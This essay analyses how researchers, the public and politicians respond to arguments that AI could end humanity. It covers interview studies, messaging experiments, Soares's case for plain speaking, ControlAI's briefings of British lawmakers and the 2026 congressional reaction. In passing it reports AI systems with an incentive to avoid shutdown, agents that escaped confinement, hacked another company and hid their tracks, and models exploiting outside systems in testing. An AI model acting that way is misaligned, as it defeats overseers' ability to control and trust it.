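In February and March 2022, Vael Gates individually interviewed 97 AI researchers about the arguments that AI could end humanity. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The interviews centred on the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Most of the researchers weren't complete newcomers, as 76% had heard of AI safety, though only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people want them to have.

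Shermohammed and Gates report in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* that the researchers were divided on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, that testing would catch failures before release, or that nobody would give a system an objective that caused such trouble. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse. Of all the researchers, 22% thought humanity would never build AGI, usually because they didn't see current methods leading to it.

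Many of these answers assume that someone competent will handle the problem. Shermohammed and Gates also describe a common belief that AI companies, governments or society at large are "on top of this". This resembles the usual explanation of the seizure experiment, in which people were slower to help when they thought others could. A researcher can hold this belief without being frightened or embarrassed.

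Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 of them (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their mind. If none of the people who weren't asked had done so, the share of all interviewees would be 25%. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these cases, and in all four the estimate came later in the conversation. Anecdotally, people who hadn't thought about AGI before were the most likely to revise their estimates.

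Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a lot for one conversation, but the figure doesn't show which way their beliefs moved, since a researcher who became more confident that the arguments were weak could also report a lasting effect.

The protective view also predicts that people will replace a failed objection with a new one without becoming less confident. Someone could test this with the 83 transcripts on the *AI Risk Discussions* website by finding where a researcher conceded a point, then checking whether they sounded less sure afterward or just moved on to another objection. Counting the common objections wouldn't be enough, because a count doesn't show the order in which people raised them.

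### Articles, a lecture and headlines

Otto Barten's group, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, including AI. In its first study, from December 2022, 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about the risk from AI. Alexia Georgiadis reports in *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Before and after, they also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% added AI to the list or moved it up.

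The group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023, using seven other news items. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

Neither study had a comparison group that read something else. People who give an estimate, read an alarming article and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to see. In *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, Chinn and Hart (2021) found that telling climate sceptics about scientific agreement shifted their views only if the researchers had also asked for those views beforehand. Part of the rise Georgiadis found could therefore come from asking twice. A minority of participants may also have produced much of the rise. If ten people in a group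 of 50 raised their estimates by 34 points and the other 40 didn't change theirs, the average would rise by 6.8 points, which is what Georgiadis found. An outreach survey by Noah Wilson is weaker evidence still, because it asked people to report their own change. After about three minutes of material, 79% said they were more concerned.

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched anonymous survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely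 unimpeded rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

Fifteen of the 89 people had heard only a little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimates and six didn't change them. None lowered them, although they had plenty of room to, since they started about as high as everyone else. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

An audience that starts at 50% is very different from the general public. People who find the idea absurd seldom spend an evening hearing about it, and 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. Some of them may have left unimpressed. Still, a strong version of the protective view predicts that at least a few newcomers will become more resistant when told that everyone is going to die, and none of these fifteen did.

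Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best-designed of these tests, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, to see five news headlines about extinction, five about AI's immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe higher than people who saw no headlines, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A comparison on a ten-point scale showed a difference in the same direction, but the evidence for it was weak.

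These shifts are small and came from a few lines of text, but they go in the same direction as the results from the weaker studies. Here, asking people twice can't be the cause.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group rated immediate harms higher than extinction when asked what AI could do and what was likely to happen. So the headlines don't seem to make readers worry less about other harms. The experiments can't show how years of such headlines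 affect news coverage or government budgets.

When Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, people rated the existential risks about the same as the immediate ones, and about the same as AI's benefits. This is odd because, taken literally, it means they considered the end of humanity about as significant as misinformation. Perhaps they had already rated the immediate harms so highly that the scale left little room for higher ratings. Or perhaps they answered within a few seconds, without picturing what the question described.

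### Believing, caring and acting

A person can think that AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity and still do nothing about it, or rarely think about it. Most of the studies so far measured belief. In Gates's interviews, 51% of the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% had done anything new at work as a result. Of 55 researchers who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The others tended to say that it wasn't their problem, that they would need to see examples in current systems, or that they weren't close enough to the forefront of such research.

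Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, set out to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person completed 15 rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each round.

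Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against each other. Someone who would sign a petition on all six themes still has to call one the least compelling, as does someone who would sign none. The result therefore can't show that the extinction messages put anyone off or that people disbelieved them. Trippenbach and colleagues mention polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But the public ranks AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, which looks more like low priority than disbelief.

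Trippenbach and colleagues offer a stronger explanation, terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and so lead them to defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. On this account, most people will actively dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". However, the message test didn't measure anxiety or defensiveness, and its results fit the theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though such weapons would also kill the reader. Death also features heavily in the children's theme. People in focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that could happen, and the concern about Raine was that a chatbot had led him to suicide.

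Another explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues fits better. People engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and being wiped out by a superintelligence resembles nothing that has happened to anyone. They use this to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did change public opinion, because viewers knew about Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. If that is right, the film succeeded even though it reminded viewers of death, and the problem with the extinction messages is that they lack anything familiar.

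### Do frightening messages cause denial?

The experiments people cite most often for this idea are about climate change. Feinberg and Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that news of a coming catastrophe threatens the belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people remove the threat by denying the catastrophe. In their first experiment, they used a questionnaire to measure belief in a just world among 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. In the second, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences meant to temporarily strengthen or weaken that belief, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Half had sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half had sentences with the opposite meaning.

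Feinberg and Willer found that among people who strongly believe the world is just, dire messages about climate change increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they offered one. People with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern. The protective view predicts almost exactly this pattern in responses to arguments about AI, because it holds that fear produces denial and that a remedy removes it.

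The samples were too small. An experiment with 45 people in two groups will miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations more often than not, and most effects of a short message are far smaller than that. Experiments this small tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. Ten years later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg and Willer themselves described the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

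Other findings about frightening or reassuring climate messages have also replicated poorly. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated their own experiment, in which a threatening message had raised young people's sense of risk and their willingness to campaign. The message had neither effect the second time. Researchers had also reported that people who want to protect the existing social order stop resisting environmental action when it is presented as patriotic. A later replication, *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, found only limited and mixed evidence for this.

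The best evidence for some kind of backlash comes from a much larger project, in which nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on 59,000 people in 63 countries. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), messages about dire consequences raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other kind of message. But among sceptics, the same messages lowered support for climate policy. These sceptics already had a position to defend, which most newcomers to the AI argument don't.

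For AI, the most direct test is an Oxford master's dissertation that Johanna summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. All three articles described the same kinds of catastrophe, but the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to prevent them.

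The frightening article raised people's estimate of the danger the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Widespread denial would have raised the share who called the risk extremely low. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which held their estimates down somewhat. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more inclined to read further and talk about the subject rather than avoid it, though these were only stated intentions.

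Readers of the hopeful article rated the danger lower than readers of the frightening article did. On the protective view, offering people a remedy should have made the danger easier to accept. But the result may not count against that view, because news that people are working on a problem is also a good reason to think the problem is smaller. A fairer test would add a remedy that works only if the public demands it, so that reading about it gives no reason to expect safety. Support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, partly because readers thought regulation would work, but the differences in support between the three articles weren't significant.

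Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and Barten's group pointed out that with one article for each emotion, something else about the articles could explain the differences. Another limit is that all these experiments pay people to read to the end. If Alexander is right that dread mainly stops people from looking, as with the unopened budgeting program, these experiments won't detect it. To test this, researchers could put the same extinction story on a news page under a frightening headline for some visitors and a dull one for others, then compare how many in each group click.

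### Who is speaking, and what other people think

If people reject the argument because its supporters seem low-status, the same argument should persuade more people when it comes from a source they respect. The Observatory's follow-up offers some support for this. After reading The Economist, 52% of participants added AI to their list of extinction risks or moved it up, compared with about 30% after two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, and about 58% in Fox.

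Each news item had only 50 readers, so chance alone could move one of these figures by about 14 points either way. The items also differed in length and content. Two appeared in Time, so trust in the outlet should have been similar, yet Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points and one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. In a reply to Otto Barten about the first study, a reader noted that an article mostly about Stephen Hawking had not been especially effective, while one of the most effective items was a CNN video built around James Barrat, a far less famous documentary filmmaker.

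Field came closer to testing prestige among AI experts. One of the four passages in the reading experiment was by Stuart Russell, whom Field chose because he is highly esteemed. But the other passages made different arguments, so even if Russell's had clearly been the most persuasive, we couldn't have known whether his name or his reasoning had persuaded people.

A better design would give everyone the same page to read and change only the name at the top. But a famous computer scientist's name is evidence about the claim as well as a mark of status, so it is sensible to trust it more. To isolate the effect of status, the study could also use the name of an admired person who knows nothing about AI, such as a popular actor. If the actor's name persuaded people as much as the scientist's did, status would explain most of the effect.

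Climate researchers have run a large test of how people respond to learning what others think. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* describes an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Those who read this became more accurate about what scientists think, by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by about 0.05, and the message had no direct effect on their support for public action.

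The second change was at most about a fifth the size of the first. The two should have been nearly equal if people simply believed whatever they thought respected others believed. But scientists aren't peers, and someone who fears being laughed at cares what colleagues think. The message also worked better on people who hadn't heard it before, so a similar message might have more effect on a newer subject like AI. Campaigners couldn't honestly use one about extinction, though, because AI experts don't agree on it.

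### Engineers and everyone else

Much of the case for the motivational views comes from people who talk to engineers and scientists. Russell based his scheme of denial, deflection and instant solutions on the responses of technical audiences, Bensinger was explaining the silence of machine learning researchers, and Bengio was explaining himself. These people have careers in AI, colleagues who judge who counts as serious, and enough knowledge to object immediately. Gates's interviewees talked about training objectives and testing before release, which few members of the public would think of.

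Most of the public hadn't considered that AI could end humanity. In December 2022, when Otto Barten's group asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, 7% mentioned AI, robots or computers. That figure rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which Barten reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Barten calls the method rough, since some participants don't take the questions seriously. It also counts only three answers, so someone who ranks AI fourth appears unaware.

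When researchers show members of the public the argument that AI could end humanity, people usually raise their estimates of the danger a little. They then go back to worrying more about other things. A theory of denial is meant to explain why well-informed people refuse to accept a conclusion, so it is of little use for understanding people who accept the conclusion and turn to other concerns. A campaigner who expects denial may spend time answering objections that nobody in the audience raised, such as that we could switch the AI off.

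Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people already working on AI safety are the unusual ones, because they can face a message about their own deaths and still act on it. They may instead be unusually willing to let an abstract argument with no precedent change their priorities. The message test can't distinguish between these explanations, but only the first requires that everyone else is reacting defensively.

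Threats to status seem to matter to the public in a way that has little to do with rejecting arguments about extinction. In a five-country survey by Trippenbach's organisation, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. In focus groups, participants often talked about respect and being replaceable, as well as pay. Being outdone by a machine appears to make these people more worried about AI, but not about extinction.

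The main experiments all took place before September 2026, when Coxon's warning reached a mass audience. Most participants encountered the argument in a survey, from a researcher they would never see again. People who have encountered it since are more likely to have heard it from friends or the news, along with other people's opinions of it. Fear of looking foolish is therefore more likely to affect them than it was to affect people filling in an anonymous online form.

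## Private concern and public silence in policy debate

People risk nothing by saying in an anonymous survey that AI worries them, but a politician who says so on television may have to defend it to voters, colleagues and donors for years. Campaigners on AI risk often report that officials who say nothing in public admit in private that they are very worried. If that is common, politicians are basing AI policy on what they dare to say in public, and the laws may be weaker than many of them would like.

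### Two scenes from 2023

At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter, whom The Independent identifies as Peter Doocy, asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of an open letter had just demanded. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, mentioned a blueprint the administration had published the previous October. The reporter then said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in Time) had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

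According to the transcript at The American Presidency Project, Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that the government had a comprehensive process in place, and after more laughter she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to a more serious topic, Russia's detention of an American journalist.

Doocy had asked the question deadpan, and Jean-Pierre's first remark was about his delivery, so people may have been laughing at him more than at the idea. She also said the administration was taking the matter very seriously. A press secretary speaks for the president, and the exchange doesn't show what she or Joe Biden privately thought. But any official watching could see that answering "No, it isn't crazy" might get them laughed at.

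Seven weeks later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Blumenthal quotes Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggests that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal calls his own biggest nightmare, and asks Altman what his is.

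Altman said he expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he called GPT-4 a tool, not a creature. Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside him, told the senators he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Given another chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He didn't mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the public statement that AI could cause it.

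Blumenthal doesn't seem to have been hiding a worry, since he would hardly have read the sentence aloud if he had wanted to avoid the subject of extinction. He more likely took a strange claim to mean something familiar. On 25 July, after the statement had come out, he opened another hearing by saying that the experts building these systems "are warning of human extinction", according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Altman, the witness, is a better example than Blumenthal of someone saying less than he thought.

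### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares (2025) makes the fullest argument that officials are privately worried about AI in his June essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he had urged the other guests, who were worried about AI, to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

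Soares thinks scenes like this are common because people who advise politicians feel uncomfortable about saying something far outside the accepted view, and mistake that discomfort for evidence that saying it would go badly. So they talk about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. The politician then never hears the real concern, or senses that the adviser is holding something back. Soares also thinks that people pick up on shame, so an adviser who sounds embarrassed about the danger teaches the politician that it is embarrassing.

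His other evidence came from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with whom they had a slight personal connection also responded well. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but none of the members of Congress who did so had been willing to endorse it publicly.

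Soares admits that this evidence is filtered. Famous people he emailed without an introduction seldom replied, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Private praise also takes little effort, so people may offer it without being worried about AI. Suppose a campaigner gives a book to 100 politicians, 20 of whom are worried. If 60% of the worried politicians praise it, and 15% of the other 80 do so out of politeness, the campaigner hears praise from 24 politicians, only half of whom are worried.

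People have also told Soares that elected officials probably just say what their supporters want to hear. This objection weakens the dinner story, because an official dining with people who fear superintelligence may also be saying what they want to hear. Preference falsification can make someone sound more worried in private than they are, as well as less worried in public. But the official's remark went well beyond what the guests had said, and someone who only wanted to please them could have agreed with them about Iran.

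### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Soares and a friend who helped draft it disagree about how speaking plainly would have affected the bill. Soares says it more or less asked AI companies to file annual safety reports, but this understates the bill, which also required developers to be able to shut their models down. During the drafting, he advised the friend and others to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that. After the veto, the friend concluded that this advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law.

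Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and that J. D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new ones. Both were treating AI as a normal young industry, so neither had understood that the people asking for regulation were afraid of extinction. Soares thinks they were misled partly because the bill was so modest, since people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports.

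He concedes that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle the matter. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" a model of what people could say in Washington, but added that although courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

Buck, the most persistent critic in the comments, asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill with a different aim, not the same one with more restrictions. He recalled warning that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, which is a much weaker claim than saying that plain speaking wins votes. He allowed that hindsight might be affecting his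 memory.

Buck also thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, advisers who spoke cautiously in 2023 may have judged their audience correctly. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive to him by the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the advances of early 2025. Another commenter argued that someone who puts the risk at 25%, and fears that a badly designed halt would make things worse, can't honestly tell a senator that the whole enterprise should simply stop. Some advisers who sound timid may therefore be reporting their views accurately.

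In the same month as the essay, some members of Congress were discussing the danger publicly. According to the transcript published by the US Congress (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a House hearing a clip from *The Matrix* and described an AI army that had broken loose from human control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes two of his colleagues at the same hearing. Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now", and Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Krishnamoorthi and others were mainly worried about China, but they showed that a member could talk about losing control of AI without being laughed at.

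### Briefing British politicians

The largest attempt to turn private concern into public statements took place in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, explained the danger to politicians and then asked them to sign a statement. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. Of those briefed, 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% of the House of Lords and 22% of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

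Most of these people hadn't been hiding a fear of superintelligence, because they knew very little about it. After the first 70 or so briefings, García Martínez (2025) estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One politician was sure that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Many of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed similarly said that somebody competent would deal with the problem. Other listeners at the briefings were defeatist and asked how anyone could manage superintelligence when governments couldn't even remove videos of suicides from the internet.

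Politicians tend to be polite about meetings even when they found them useless, so García Martínez counted what they did afterwards. About one in three of those briefed by May 2025 signed the statement. More than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026, although several staffers and MPs had predicted before the campaign that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

This is good evidence for Soares's claim that political insiders overestimate the harm of speaking plainly. It is weaker evidence that the signatories feared extinction, because a politician who thought extinction very unlikely could sign the statement honestly. The statement accurately reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but signing it doesn't require agreeing with them. The signatories themselves claim only that superintelligent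 systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

Support grew slowly at first, and the first ten signatories were the hardest to find. Growth was then steady until 40 or 50 people had signed, when supporters began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work. The threshold model predicts this pattern when people wait for others to go first, but news also spreads this way among people who had never heard it. García Martínez also mentions other causes, including sexualised deepfakes, which made the harm from AI more visible.

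In 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation of the campaign. They don't work for ControlAI, but they disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with it and that some of its staff helped found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and reported that about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, the campaign's roughly 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so around 47 people must have signed by email or before their meeting began, perhaps because colleagues already had. Some of the 160 were probably repeat meetings or meetings with staff, so the number who signed without a briefing is probably higher.

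lgonza and the co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained 246 politicians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year. But the evaluation starts the clock in December 2024, and García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. From then, the rate is about 75 a year. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years, or 118 a year, though on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to less, and with far more staff.

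The campaign changed what politicians said more than what the government did. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The Commons had not yet considered it when the evaluation came out. Most of the campaign's signatories were backbenchers or peers, who don't run departments. Over the same period, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI.

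### Denunciation as a political tool

Politicians who speak up also have to expect attacks on their motives. Seth Baum, who suggested that superintelligence could threaten people's self-worth, also wrote a 2018 paper called *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He looked at how companies had promoted doubt about the dangers of tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming to avoid regulation, and asked whether the same could happen with AI. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence so far was honest, but that AI companies might come to have a strong financial reason to encourage it. He expected them to succeed, because the subject is uncertain and they would have plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

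Baum was partly right, since the industry does spend heavily to influence regulation. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for two political funds to use against American candidates they considered unsupportive of AI development. A member of Congress might reasonably fear that spending more than ridicule. Baum's comparison with tobacco companies fits less well in another respect, because they didn't announce that cigarettes could kill everyone. The heads of several AI companies have said that AI could, so their opponents can attack the warning as a sales technique without discussing whether it is true.

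People use the label "doomer" in a similar way. They apply it both to Yudkowsky, who expects extinction unless governments halt AI development, and to people who put the risk at 5% and want safety tests. People in the second group then have to start by explaining that they don't expect doom. The word can be fair shorthand for someone who does, but it becomes denunciation when people use it instead of answering that person's argument.

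David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation harming start-ups. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules to suit themselves, so Sacks was calling Anthropic a bootlegger in Andreessen's sense.

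Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it had no interest in harming them. He pointed out that the main requirements of the California law Anthropic had supported applied only to large developers, and that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the claim that the law was meant to crush start-ups, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gained nothing. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when a law makes its larger rivals publish them too.

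Clark had faced the opposite complaint four months earlier, after testifying at the hearing where Krishnamoorthi showed *The Matrix*. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused him of repeatedly backing off and stressing lesser concerns when members asked direct questions. If Clark was holding back, he doesn't seem to have been trying to frighten Congress into action. But he may have judged that sworn testimony called for a different tone from a personal essay.

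Some people who fear extinction from AI want to denounce its developers. In the comments on Soares's essay, Geoffrey Miller argued that nobody would believe warnings from people who were unwilling to call AI developers evil and ostracise them. He thought that moral stigma had helped to end slavery and restrict chemical weapons. A commenter who works on alignment at OpenAI, and so was one of those Miller wanted to ostracise, replied that the tactic would only make its targets less willing to talk. Soares had said that "courage" meant naming the problem plainly, which a person can do politely.

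### September 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated marketing ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Cruz and Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

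Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes proposals for a kill switch in every AI system, a pause, a ban on superintelligence and a special committee. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by company staff and included statements from lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully with AI policy (*US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, The Straits Times).

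Some of the loudest voices after Coxon's post belonged to people who were already worried, but they had spoken publicly before it, so they are not evidence that the post ended a silence. On 3 September, five days before the post, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu had already argued for a kill switch, citing cases in which AI models exploited vulnerabilities in outside systems during testing.

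*What Washington Says About AGI* is a rough record of public statements about AI by members of Congress. A LessWrong user had one AI model collect every member's statements and another score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those were mainly or only worried about losing a race to China. The first model found no substantial statement from 151 members. The scores are noisy, and a commenter who works in policy warned that politicians' statements can differ from both their beliefs and their votes.

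Solender, Reuters, the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times and International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* together name 20 lawmakers who pressed for some response that week. Seven were among those the LessWrong user had listed as taking AGI seriously. The other 13 had said less or nothing before, and their silence is what needs explaining. Journalists tend to name prominent politicians, so lawmakers like these 13 probably made up a larger share of the dozens who spoke.

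From the reports, these 13 lawmakers seem more likely to have been reacting to news than to have been hiding their concern. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times, said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to resigning researchers and to models breaking out of their laboratories. Several such events had come close together. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe AI agents that escaped their confines, hacked another company and seemed to hide their tracks, followed by a letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the industry to slow down.

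Geoffrey Hinton had already spoken of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, and Cruz had heard the same figures from Elon Musk. In International Business Times, Cruz recalls asking Musk on his podcast the year before how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and thinking "holy crap" at the answer. Soares, who mentions the same podcast, found Cruz a bit dismissive at the time. After Coxon's post, Cruz went on television and called the subject scary. He already knew the estimate and had discussed it in public, so neither new information nor a hidden worry explains the change very well. He may have found the warning more believable from someone who had given up shares to make it, or he may have noticed how many voters had seen it.

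Voters' attention could explain much of the rest. An election was eight weeks away, and the widely read post gave every politician a reason to have an opinion. It also made the subject safer, since lawmakers could respond to what everyone was discussing instead of raising it alone. Some Democrats used it to attack their opponents, including Representative Joe Morelle, who said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing for four years. If attention was the main cause, the same lawmakers should have gone quiet as the public lost interest, while those who had learned something or stopped hiding their views should have kept speaking.

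The outburst had little immediate effect on policy. The House had four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centres but no broader push to regulate AI. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reports that Trump, when asked, said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction and was worried about losing to China. The House's Republican leaders would have controlled what came to a vote even if every worried member of Congress had spoken.

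One senior Democrat, who would speak only anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In March 2023 an official might have kept quiet about a fear of extinction to avoid ridicule, but by September 2026 at least one Democrat preferred not to express doubt by name. Nobody knows how many others kept their doubts private, so an anonymous poll of Congress that week might have found less worry than members were expressing in public.

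## Effects on people who work on AI safety

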